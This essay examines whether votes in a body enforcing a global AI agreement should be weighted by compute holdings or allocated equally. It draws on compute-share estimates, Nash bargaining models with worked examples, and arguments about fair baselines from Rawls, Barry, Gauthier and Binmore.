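# Seats by power or by moral equality in enforceable global AI agreements

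## What is in dispute, and who holds the leverage

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would need a body to run it, and the dispute is over who votes in that body and how much each vote counts. Realists expect the agreement to hold only if the states and companies that control AI computing power get weight to match, while egalitarians want states, or persons, to count equally. Suppose the agreement caps the size of the largest AI training runs, inspectors report a data centre over the cap, and the body votes on whether to order the operator to shut it down. If every state has one vote, a hundred states without a large data centre between them can close one in Texas or Inner Mongolia. If votes follow computing power, the United States can decide the matter more or less alone, even when the data centre is American.

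A seat is a place in such a body, with whatever vote, weight or veto comes with it. Vote weight is the share of all votes that one member casts, and a veto is one member's right to block a decision that the others support. Vote weight can be a poor guide to voting power, which is how often a member's vote decides the outcome. If two members hold 49% of the votes each and a third holds 2%, any two make a majority, so all three have equal voting power. Some bodies use a double majority, which requires a majority in each of two groups or by two different counts. The Council of the European Union passes most measures this way, with at least 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

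Compute here means the advanced chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI. An agreement is enforceable if its members, or technical means such as monitoring hardware, can detect and penalise breaches. Participation is whether a party joins and stays in, and compliance is whether a member follows the rules when doing so is against its interests. A state can easily do one without the other. Leverage is how much a party can benefit itself, or harm the others, by staying out or leaving. It depends on what each party would get with no deal, which is called its disagreement point.

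### Who holds the compute

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The American share seems to be growing. It was 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same analysis. China has a larger share by number of chips, about 18% of the world total, but many of its chips are weaker models.

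An older set of figures, still in circulation, comes from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-hosted memo that gave the United States about 75% of global capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The US and Chinese figures are based on Epoch AI's count of GPU clusters (groups of AI chips that work together) as of May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which describes that kind of data, presents 75% as a share of the machines in its dataset, which was far from complete. The memo's chart adds up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one Nvidia chip, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world total at 17.1 million. China's apparent drop from 15% to 10% may therefore reflect a change of method as much as any change in China.

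China can also use more compute than it has on its own soil. Chinese firms legally rent American chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that this remote access would supply about 24% of China's total compute by the end of 2026, three quarters of it from South-east Asia, as iG reported in *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). ChinaTalk, in *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, put the rented share at two-fifths. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of all Chinese compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The parties would have to settle these numbers before they could weight votes by compute, and they would have strong reasons to dispute them.

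Ownership by company is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The developers of the best-known models mostly rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic get the great bulk of theirs from cloud companies, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts as the owners of those chips. An order to shut down a training run might therefore go through a cloud company with no stake in the model to a developer that owns no data centre.

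Fewer firms operate further up the supply chain. Stanford HAI found that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total compute and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. ASML does not ship those machines to China, according to CNBC, as cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. China still produces few substitutes for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

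Washington already uses this position without a treaty. In November 2026 it announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to firms with non-American headquarters in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The same measures bar Chinese chip designers from using foreign foundries such as TSMC and Samsung, and require data centres in third countries to get an American licence before supplying significant computing power to Chinese firms, as The Straits Times reported in *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. China also has leverage through rare earth minerals, and has restricted their supply to the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*.

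Compute share is only a rough proxy for leverage. The Netherlands and Taiwan have little of the world's compute but could stop much of its growth. Malaysia designs no leading AI chips, but an agreement that tracked chips would need its customs officers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. The location of a company's headquarters also doesn't settle which government can control it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain through companies headquartered there, but to only one through its territory. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through its territory. They caution that neither kind of link establishes government control. A data centre in Johor,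 Malaysia, may run American-designed chips, made in Taiwan on Dutch machines, for a Chinese customer, so at least five governments could claim that their cooperation matters to shutting it down.

Making votes match leverage could also leave China unable to block decisions against it. If votes followed the October estimate, the United States would have 72 out of 100, China 10 and everyone else 18. Under simple majority, the United States would decide everything and China's voting power would be zero. With an 85% threshold, which the International Monetary Fund requires for amendments, the United States could block any decision but would need 13 more votes to pass one, which it could get without China. A shutdown order against a Chinese data centre could then pass over China's objection. China could block it alone only if the threshold were above 90%. A realist who thinks the agreement needs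 China would have to ask for something other than votes in proportion to compute, probably a veto or a double majority.

### The realist argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agreement on AI is enforceable only if the parties with leverage cooperate, by joining and by complying.
2. Those parties cooperate only if membership is better for them than staying out.
3. Membership is better for them than staying out only if their formal weight matches their leverage.
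4. So an agreement on AI is enforceable only if formal weight matches leverage.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The easiest premise to accept is that an enforceable agreement needs cooperation from parties with leverage. John Mearsheimer, in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. On that view, a shutdown order would have little effect unless strong states were willing to back it. One can accept the premise for AI without going that far. If the American government refused to act against an American data centre, the other members would be left with sanctions or sabotage, and many of them buy their AI from American companies.

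Parties cooperate only when membership beats staying out, but staying out may not preserve the status quo. Lloyd Gruber pointed out in *Ruling the World* (2000) that states sometimes join arrangements that leave them worse off than before. A powerful group goes ahead by itself, the old situation disappears, and joining becomes the better of two bad choices for the outsiders. Abecassis and colleagues see mid-sized economies in a similar position. States that cannot build frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems or limit their use of AI and fall behind. Such states might accept a poor seat. The memo proposes that they pool chips, researchers and data, and claims that doing so would, among other benefits, give them more weight in shaping global AI governance. Because leverage can change, a voting formula fixed to 2026 figures might fit badly a few years later.

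The third premise, that only matching weight makes membership worthwhile, is the most open to challenge, though it has some support. Stephen Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that even when states would all gain from a common rule, they fight over which rule to adopt, and that power determines the outcome, partly by deciding who takes part and under what procedure. If so, strong states have good reason to care about seats. Forethought's review of the literature likewise lists weighted voting as a way to make it easier to get powerful states to join, since the other members are more likely to use the body to exploit a state that has few votes.

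A state that cares about votes may still join without the votes it wants. It may accept an equal vote if the treaty text fixes the main obligations and leaves little to decide later, or if it can withdraw at short notice. Members could also sell chips only to other members, which would give states a reason to join whatever the voting rule. And a powerful state may not need extra votes to get its way. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) found that members of the world trade system were formally equal and decided by consensus, yet the United States and the European Community dominated the outcomes. Much of that dominance came from controlling drafts and agendas, and from being able to take their markets elsewhere. This fits the realist view that powerful states shape outcomes, but it counts against the claim that power must be reflected in the voting rule.

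The general record of international organisations is also some evidence against that claim. In a dataset that Forethought cites, about 45% of them used majority voting, 35% unanimity and only 20% weighted votes, so powerful states evidently sit in many bodies where their vote counts the same as any other member's. But many of those bodies have little authority over anything their strongest members care about, which makes them a poor guide to a body that can close data centres. Forethought's summary of the theory also counts against the realist, because it associates unanimity with high compliance and weighted voting with lower compliance. This is weak evidence, since the review is a self-described rough note from about 20 hours of work, with much of the information drawn from conversations with language models.

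Someone can endorse the conclusion as a prediction or as a justification. The prediction is that powerful parties will stay out or break the rules unless they get matching weight, and history can count for or against it. The justification is that they ought to have more say, which does not follow from the prediction. Someone could think that Washington would walk away from an equal vote and still see extra American votes as a regrettable concession needed to get any agreement. Someone could also think that states with the most compute deserve more say because they would bear most of the losses from a shutdown, even though they would probably join on equal terms. Writers who move from "they will not accept less" to "they are entitled to more" need a further moral premise, and whether a threat to stay out can supply one is a separate question.

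### The egalitarian position

Egalitarians argue that if the dangers of advanced AI fall on everybody, owning the chips gives no one a larger claim to decide which risks to run. The equal-states version of this view gives each state one vote, in line with the sovereign equality proclaimed in the United Nations Charter. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) makes a milder appeal of this kind. It calls for "giving every nation a voice" in global AI standards through the United Nations, but concedes that the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. The equal-persons version weights votes by population so that each human being counts the same. With one vote per state, Tuvalu, with roughly ten thousand people, counts for as much as India. With votes weighted by population, India and China together would have about 35% of the votes and the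 United States about 4%. A double majority of states and people, like the European one, is a compromise between the two versions, and it takes no account of compute.

### Three questions for the historical cases

Governments have faced versions of this choice before, over nuclear weapons, the deep seabed, the ozone layer and communications satellites. Three questions apply to each case.

The first question is whether powerful states joined. If a strong state joins a body with equal votes, that is evidence against the realist prediction, provided the body could do something the state would mind. Staying out supports the prediction only if the voting rule was a serious part of the state's reason.

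The next question is whether powerful members complied when the rules went against their interests. It is easy for a member to keep a promise not to do something it had no plans to do, or to obey a body whose decisions it can veto. The informative cases are those in which the rules required a member to give up money, weapons or freedom of action, and it either did so or refused.

The last dispute is whether votes persuade reluctant powers to sign, or other concessions do. Negotiators often change a treaty's voting rule and its substance together. If a reluctant power then signs, the new votes may have persuaded it, or it may have wanted the lower fees, the technology or the weaker obligations that came with them.

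## A worked bargain between a compute-rich bloc and the rest

The realist argument assumes that if membership must beat staying out, formal weight must match leverage. A small invented bargain is enough to test this assumption. Bloc A has most of the world's compute, and bloc B is everyone else. An AI treaty would be worth a total of 100, which they can divide however they agree. Without a treaty, A gets 40 by pressing ahead with its own data centres, and B gets 10. This pair of payoffs is the disagreement point, and each bloc's payoff is its fallback. The fallbacks add up to 50, so the treaty creates a surplus of 50. A will refuse any deal that gives it less than 40, and B will refuse any that gives it less than 10, so every division from 40 for A and 60 for B to 90 for A and 10 for B remains possible.

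### The Nash bargaining solution

The usual way to pick one division out of that range comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he asked how much two rational people should expect to get from a chance to cooperate. He set a few conditions for a reasonable answer and proved that only one rule meets them all.

One condition is efficiency: the parties never settle on a deal when another would make both better off. In the example, they divide all 100. Another is symmetry. If the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally, which Nash took to express equal bargaining skill. The independence condition applies if the parties would choose 65/35 from the full range, and then A's legislature announces that it will reject anything below 55. They should still choose 65/35, since it is still available. Nash also measured each party's satisfaction from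 the point of no cooperation, and the result does not depend on the units each party uses.

The rule that meets these conditions is to multiply the two parties' gains over their fallbacks and choose the division with the largest product. If A receives x, B receives 100 − x, and the product is (x − 40)(90 − x). An even split gives 10 × 40 = 400. A 65/35 split gives 25 × 25 = 625, the largest possible product. When the parties can transfer value point for point, as here, the rule gives both the same gain, so A gets half of the total plus half of the difference between the fallbacks, or (100 + 40 − 10)/2 = 65.

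In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule that drops the independence condition and gives each party a gain in proportion to the largest gain it could have hoped for. Their rule also produces 65/35 in the original example. But once A's legislature rules out any share below 55 for A, B can hope for 45 at most, and A's share under their rule rises to about 69. A government with a stubborn legislature may therefore get more than Nash's rule would give it.

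### Moving the fallbacks

A gets 15 more than an even split would give it, entirely because its fallback is higher than B's. The rule gives both parties the same gain over their fallbacks, 25 each. If A builds more data centres and its fallback rises to 60, it gets (100 + 60 − 10)/2 = 75, although the treaty is worth no more than before. A gets half a point more in the deal for each point that its own fallback rises or B's falls.

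The shared danger that egalitarians appeal to does not make the terms of this bargain more equal. If both blocs come to expect that they would lose 10 each in an unregulated race, their fallbacks drop to 30 and 0 and the surplus grows to 70, but A still gets 65. B gets a better deal only if A expects to lose more from a race than B does, as it might if the first serious accidents were likely to happen in A's data centres.

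A can also improve its terms by weakening B's fallback. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) has each party commit, before the talks, to a threat it will carry out if they fail. The threats then determine the disagreement point. Suppose A can cut off chip sales to B, which would lower B's fallback from 10 to 0 and A's own by 2. The disagreement point becomes 38 for A and 0 for B, and A gets (100 + 38 − 0)/2 = 69. A never loses the 2, because the parties reach a deal. If A had to take the loss in advance, as a country does when it imposes chip export controls before any talks, it would get 70, or 68 after the loss. The calculation doesn't show whether such a threat ought to improve A's terms, which is a moral question.

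On these assumptions, each bloc benefits from any threat that would hurt the other more than itself. Suppose B can withhold minerals, which would make B lose 3 and A lose 10. With both blocs' threats in place, the disagreement point is 28 for A and −3 for B, and A gets 65.5. Both blocs would have prepared embargoes, but A's share would differ by only half a point from what it was before the threats.

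The threats also have to be believable. If the talks failed, A would lose 2 by hurting B and gain nothing, so B might reasonably expect A not to carry out its threat. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, warn that Nash's results on threats mean little unless the parties can commit to carrying out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found this much less of a problem when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly. Governments do, so an embargo threat over AI is probably more credible than the one-off model suggests.

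### Counting power twice

A weighted form of Nash's rule can give one party more than half the surplus. Anbarci and Sun credit it to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who proposed it in 1972. Each party has a bargaining weight, and the weights add to one. The rule raises each party's gain to the power of its weight before multiplying the gains together. When the parties can divide the total freely, each receives its fallback plus its weight times the surplus. With a weight of 0.8, A gets 40 + 0.8 × 50 = 80, and B gets 20.

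The 80/20 weighting counts A's power twice. The difference in fallbacks already raises A's share from 50 to 65, and the weights raise it from 65 to 80 because of the same data centres. A realist might defend the weights by pointing out that A's fallback is four times as large as B's. The realist could also call the result proportional, since A would get 80 if the parties ignored the surplus and divided the whole 100 in proportion to their fallbacks. But 80 is still 15 more than A's fallback would win for it against an equally skilled opponent.

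Unequal weights make sense when they represent something the fallbacks leave out, such as patience. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes bargaining as a series of offers and counter-offers in which both sides lose by waiting. When the offers follow each other quickly, the more patient side gets more. If B discounts the future at 8% a year and A at 2%, the survey's formula gives A a weight of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8, so an 80/20 weighting requires B to be four times as impatient as A. Having a lot of compute doesn't obviously make a bloc patient. If A expects its lead to grow, it can wait, but if it fears that a rival is catching up, it may be in more of a hurry than B.

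Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) proposes a model in which each party chooses how tough to be, and more toughness raises the risk that the talks collapse. In this model, the more risk-averse party gets a smaller share. This could favour either bloc, depending on which is more afraid of a world without a treaty.

A realist can also derive the weights from power. József Sákovics helped to develop a model in which the outcome of a negotiation depends on how an open conflict between the parties would end, and which relates their power in that conflict to unequal Nash weights. Because these weights already reflect A's strength in the conflict that the parties are avoiding, a realist who uses them has no reason to count that strength again.

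### Four equal seats

Suppose instead that B is three separate states, each with a fallback of 3⅓, and that equal seats give all four parties a bargaining weight of a quarter. Nash's conditions extend to any number of players, as Rasmusen notes, and again give each party the same gain, here 12.5. A gets 52.5 and the other three get 47.5 between them. A has most of the compute and only a quarter of the weight, but it still does better than the 40 it would have on its own. Giving A more than its fallback therefore does not by itself require weight in proportion to power. Even with 193 equally weighted parties, the number of UN members, A would get about 40.26.

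A gain of 0.26 is negligible, and a realist will say that A would not settle for 52.5 either if it could hold out for 65. That is probably right, but A does not need extra votes to get 65. It can accept one seat in four and ask for another 12.5 through lower fees, a longer phase-in or better access to the other members' markets. A's power would then shape the terms even though all the seats are equal, much as Steinberg found in the world trade system.

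The result also depends on who counts as a party. Splitting B into three raised its combined payoff from 35 to 47.5, although its members gained no compute. If A then also negotiated as three states, there would be six equal parties and the division would return to 65/35. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, linked the weighted rule to this kind of replication, in which one side of a two-person bargain becomes several players. This is awkward for egalitarians who want one vote per state, because existing borders then decide how the surplus divides, and someone who cares about the equality of persons has no reason to accept states as the right units.

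The quarter shares are also less certain than the two-party result. Binmore and colleagues give an example, due to Avner Shaked, in which three players take turns proposing a division and all of them have to accept. If the players value a payoff one round later at half or more of its present worth, any division can be an equilibrium, because what each player accepts depends on what it expects the others to do next. So 52.5 is one of many plausible outcomes for A, and some of the others would give A more.

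### When leverage is only an outside option

So far A's 40 has counted in full, because the calculation treated it as a fallback. Some models of haggling imply that it should count for nothing. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that offers and counter-offers lead to Nash's division when the pressure to settle is slight, provided one chooses the right disagreement point. If only the passing of time pushes the parties to settle, the right point is what each of them gets while the talks continue. What a party could get by quitting for good is an outside option, which enters the calculation differently.

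Suppose neither bloc gets anything while they negotiate, and A can quit at any time and take 40. If the blocs are equally patient, they settle at 50/50. A might threaten to walk out unless it gets more, but B can see that A would then get 40 instead of 50, so the split stays at 50/50. If A's outside option is 60, the threat is credible, since A would rather leave than accept 50. B then offers 60, just enough to keep A from leaving, and takes the remaining 40, which is better than the 10 it would get alone. If both blocs could do better alone than in the bargain, there would be no deal.

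| What A could get alone | A's share if this is its fallback | A's share if this is only an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 50 |
| 40 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 75 | 60 |
| 70 | 80 | 70 |

The middle column keeps B's fallback at 10, while the right-hand column shows the case where neither side gets anything during the talks. A's first 50 points of independent strength add 25 to its share in the middle column and nothing in the right-hand one.

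There is some laboratory evidence for the right-hand column. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) reported that their prediction, that an outside option matters only if the bargainer would really leave, did well against the conventional one. But Kahn and Murnighan (1993) ran a broader test in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varying the outside options, the cost of delay, the chance that the game would end and who moved first. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the outcomes were often wasteful. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to move in the predicted direction, so the theory is perhaps a better guide to who gains from a change than to exact shares.

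The result also depends on when a party can leave. In the standard version, a player can quit only after turning down an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Shaked found that if a player can quit as soon as the other side refuses its own offer, as a trader on the telephone can by hanging up, there are several equilibria, and the other side believes the threat to leave in only some of them. A government that announces a final offer and recalls its delegation is trying to leave in this second way, before the other side can make a counteroffer.

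Compute looks more like a fallback than an outside option. A's data centres keep training models and earning money during the talks, so A doesn't have to leave to benefit from them. The survey by Binmore and colleagues treats strikes in the same way. In a wage dispute, the terms depend on what the workers and the firm each live on during the strike. By this reasoning, the realist can keep the 65/35 split, or something near it.

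If both blocs stopped their large training runs during the talks, A would get little from its biggest machines until it signed or walked out. Its 40 would then be close to a pure outside option, and if B also got nothing during the talks, the split would move from 65/35 to 50/50. B therefore has a reason beyond safety to ask for such a standstill before the talks begin, and A has a reason to refuse.

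Talks can also collapse without anyone choosing to leave, for example after an election or a military crisis. If the parties mostly fear this, the survey places the disagreement point at what each side would have after the collapse, and compute counts in full again. In mixed cases, compute counts only in part. Suppose the talks have a 10% chance per year of collapsing, both sides discount the future at 10% a year, and neither gets anything in the meantime. The survey's formula then counts half of what each side would have after a collapse. A bargains as if its fallback were 20 and B's were 5, so A gets 57.5.

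### Votes on what comes later

The realist's best reply is that votes settle later decisions that the treaty's drafters can't foresee. Nobody knows which chips or training methods will matter in five years, so the members will have to vote on new caps and exemptions, and in each vote A could lose part of what it gained by signing. Any of the four parties in the example could refuse to sign the treaty, but once they have signed, three of them may be able to bind the fourth. Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, discuss models of such assemblies, where members decide by majority how to divide a prize or an endless series of prizes.

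Suppose A holds one of four equal seats, and the other three may outvote it on a later question, which would lower A's payoff by 20. If the chance of this is 0.5, A expects 52.5 − 10 = 42.5 and still signs. If the chance is 0.7, A expects 52.5 − 14 = 38.5 and stays out. The threshold is 0.625. A powerful state can therefore be right to reject equal seats even when the initial terms are good for it, and the realist is correct that the voting rule can decide whether it joins. How common such cases are depends on how much the treaty leaves undecided, and a shared danger makes them rarer. If both blocs think a race would leave each of them another 10 worse off, the four-seat deal gives A 47.5 against a fallback of 30, and A would sign at any chance of being outvoted below 0.875.

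A larger share is one way to bring A back into the agreement. With the 65 of the two-party deal, A would expect 45 even if it were certain to lose the later vote. A veto limited to those later decisions would also work. It removes the risk, so A expects 52.5 again without any change to the division of the surplus or the number of seats. Extra votes are a cruder solution. Under simple majority, A needs half of all votes to stop the other three from outvoting it, and one more vote would let it decide everything alone.

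How much the veto harms the others depends on which decisions it covers. If it covers only new rules, such as a lower cap on training runs, A remains bound by the treaty it signed, and the others lose only the chance to tighten it. If it also covers enforcement of existing rules, A can exceed the cap and then block the order to shut down its data centre, so the agreement no longer constrains the party with the most compute. The drafters would have to separate rule-making from enforcement in advance, but some decisions involve both. For example, a vote on whether a new type of chip counts towards the cap could be a technical ruling or a way to close half of A's data centres.

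A right to withdraw would also protect A. If it lost the vote, A would have 32.5 by staying and 40 by leaving, so it would leave. Signing would therefore never make A worse off than its fallback, and A would join whatever its chance of losing. But the treaty would lose A just when the rules began to harm A's interests. The other members can foresee this and may prefer not to call the vote, which gives A influence beyond its single vote.

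This protection lasts only as long as A can still get 40 outside the treaty. If membership has required A to scrap data centres or share chip designs, it may now get only 30 by leaving, so it would stay and accept 32.5. A state that expects the treaty to reduce its leverage in this way has good reason to want a veto from the start, and a right to withdraw would not be an adequate substitute.

### Unknown fallbacks and deals that may not bind

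All these figures assume that each party can put a number on its satisfaction and trade it with the other point for point. That is roughly true of money but not of safety, because a treaty that prevents an accident benefits every state, and A cannot hand part of its safety to B. The blocs could divide only chips, fees, market access and the burden of inspections, so some of the divisions between 40/60 and 90/10 may not exist in practice.

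Nash also assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences. In talks about AI the parties would disagree about the fallbacks, since even the size of China's chip stock is uncertain. Suppose A thinks its own fallback is 60 while B thinks A's fallback is 40. A expects to get 75 and B expects to get 35, which adds up to 10 more than there is to divide. The talks may fail over that 10, even though a treaty would leave both better off whichever of them is right. A also has an incentive to exaggerate its fallback, so B cannot take its word. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, modeled this kind of ignorance in talks where either side can try to impose a settlement by legal, military or political means. Imposing one brings losses, and only the side that would bear them knows how large they are.

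Finally, Nash's theory assumes that the parties keep their deal. Getting them to do so is much of the difficulty with an AI agreement, since a member may sign because membership beats staying out and then find that a secret training run beats both. Suppose either bloc could gain 15 by cheating undetected, but if inspectors caught it, the treaty would end and both blocs would return to their fallbacks. Under the 65/35 deal, each bloc has 25 to lose and is deterred if the chance of getting caught is above 37.5%. Under the 80/20 deal, A has 40 to lose and is deterred by a chance of about 27%, while B has only 10 to lose and is deterred only by a chance of at least 60%. Better terms for A therefore make A easier to police and B harder to police, and inspectors would have far more territory to cover in B.

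## Whether threats should count

In the worked bargain, bloc A raised its share from 65 to 69 by threatening to cut off chip sales to B. Anyone who thinks A has no right to the extra 4 needs a moral baseline, which is a disagreement point chosen because it is fair rather than because it is what would happen without a deal. Philosophers have argued about such baselines since the 1950s.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

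R. B. Braithwaite set out the example in his 1954 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, published a year later as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in adjoining flats where each can hear the other. Each likes best to play alone, and would rather listen to the other than have both play or neither. Matthew prefers both playing to silence, while Luke prefers silence. If they fail to agree, both will play, which is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. Braithwaite concluded that a fair division would give Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

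Suppes's (1958) *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* explains that Braithwaite's method has two stages. It first treats the dispute as a contest in which each man tries to come out as far ahead of the other as he can. It then lets them cooperate to reach the best outcome that preserves the resulting gap. Matthew's tolerance for noise gives him an advantage in the contest, which the settlement preserves. The method also needs a common unit for measuring the two men's satisfaction. Braithwaite derived one from the geometry of a parabola, but Suppes doubted that this derivation would do much to persuade the two men.

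Nash's rule is far harsher on Luke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. Luke gets 1 from playing alone, 1/2 from listening to Matthew, 1/6 from silence and 0 when both play. Matthew gets 1 from playing alone, 2/9 from listening to Luke, 1/9 when both play and 0 from silence. If both men would play without a deal (the disagreement point), Nash's rule gives Matthew 13 evenings out of 14. If both would stay silent, it gives him 29 out of 42, or about 69%. The payoffs are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the disagreement point.

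In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) thought that Braithwaite's analysis had clearly gone wrong. Suppose Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke, now a violinist, plays at the same time. Braithwaite's analysis would then let Matthew play as often as he liked. Rawls objected that Braithwaite had taken the men's preferences and circumstances as given, when he needed a morally acceptable starting point.

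Rawls's general claim is that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He grants that force can rank competing claims, as trial by combat does. But he argues that people accept principles of justice to avoid settling their claims by force and cunning, so ranking claims by the capacity to intimidate defeats the purpose. This argument depends on a view of what justice is for. Someone who regards justice as a truce between people who could hurt each other will reply that the truce has to reflect how much each could hurt the other.

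Rawls's alternative is the original position, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, their abilities or their society's circumstances. A delegate who did not know whether she represented the United States or Malawi would have little reason to want votes weighted by compute. She might still accept the realist's voting rule if she believed that no treaty could hold without it, but she could not ask for it on the grounds that her own country has the chips. Rawls's later work repeats the point about accumulated power. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a passage in which he says that a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time". Rawls was writing about citizens of one society, and extending the claim to states needs further argument.

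Matthew has an advantage because he minds a breakdown less than Luke does. A government that worries little about AI accidents has the same advantage over one that worries a lot, because an unregulated race looks less bad to it. If threats and fallbacks count in full, a state that cares less about the shared danger gets better terms in the treaty meant to reduce it.

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry returned to the musicians, whom he called noxious neighbours, to separate two ideas of justice. Under justice as mutual advantage, terms are just if they leave everyone better off than they would be without a deal, whatever the reasons for their different starting points. Under justice as impartiality, terms are just if nobody could reasonably reject the principles behind them from a position of equality. Barry objects to the first idea because an agreement can benefit both sides and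 still do little more than reflect who was stronger at the start. Pelligra's newspaper column *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail* applies this to an indebted country that accepts harsh conditions from an international lender because default would hurt it far more than the lender. A country that has to choose between a poor seat in an AI treaty and losing its supply of chips would be in much the same position. On Barry's view, the country's gain from signing may explain why it signs but cannot show that the terms are just.

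### The case for counting power

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) derives morality from bargaining between people who care only about their own interests, but Gauthier doesn't count every advantage they might bring to the bargain. His proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids people to better their own position by making someone else worse off, unless they have to do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. To judge whether A has made B worse off, Gauthier compares B's position with what it would have been if A had been absent. The baseline therefore excludes gains from coercion but includes gains from talent and effort. His rule for dividing the surplus differs from Nash's, but both rules give the same result in the worked bargain, so only the choice of baseline affects the outcome there.

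Gauthier defends the proviso partly on grounds of stability. He imagines masters who offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off without the coercion, so the slaves agree. Once the coercion ends, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving. States that accept poor terms under threat of a chip embargo would have a similar reason to comply only until they found another supplier.

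The economist Ken Binmore shares this concern with stability but draws the opposite lesson. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he requires a social contract to be stable first, efficient second and fair third. Because no outside power exists to enforce the contract, it is stable only if each party does best by keeping to it as long as the others do. In a British Academy lecture, Binmore (2007) argued that all the fairness norms people use in daily life share the structure of Rawls's original position. In his view, these norms help people settle on one of the stable arrangements, but they cannot make an unstable one last.

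This argument is serious in the case of AI because no world government would enforce the treaty. If A would do better outside the treaty, it will probably leave or cheat, however fair the baseline. The weakest states may also lose the most if the treaty fails, because they have no data centres to fall back on and would still suffer from other countries' accidents. Someone who cares mainly about those states therefore has good reason to give A whatever keeps it in the treaty.

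But Binmore's requirement supports less than realists usually want it to. In the worked bargain, A does better inside the treaty at any share above 40. A may need somewhat more than 40 for the fear of losing the treaty to stop it from cheating, but it doesn't need 65 if inspections are good. An even split could also be stable. Power limits which divisions are possible but leaves room to argue about fairness within those limits.

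### Three baselines for a country without chips

Malawi has more than 20 million people and no large AI data centres. What it could claim from an AI treaty depends heavily on the moral baseline.

The parties could start from equal shares of the benefits and then ask what would justify a departure. Rawls uses equality as a benchmark in this way within a society and allows inequalities that improve the position of the worst off. Malawi could then claim a share of the treaty's benefits without having contributed any compute. The size of its share would depend on whether the parties count states or people, since Malawi is about 0.5% of the members of the United Nations but only about 0.3% of the world's population. One objection is that somebody paid for the data centres and would have built fewer of them if the gains went equally to everyone. Equal division is also limited by what powerful states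 will accept. If A were the United States and the worked bargain divided its 100 by population, A would get about 4 and would refuse.

Gauthier's proviso sets a baseline in which no one is harmed by another. A keeps the benefits of its compute as long as they don't come at other people's expense. Malawi would have no American chips if the United States did not exist, so an American refusal to sell them leaves it no worse off in Gauthier's sense. But if Washington stops a Dutch or Taiwanese firm from selling, it deprives Malawi of chips it could have had, although Washington might appeal to the exception for protecting its own position. The proviso also covers the dangers of a race. Suppose A's large training runs expose B to accidents that leave it 10 worse off, and A has to compensate B for them. A's fallback drops from 40 to 30, B's rises from 10 to 20, and A gets 55 under Nash's rule,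 10 less than before. This baseline gives Malawi a claim to protection and compensation, but not to a share of the wealth that harmless AI produces.

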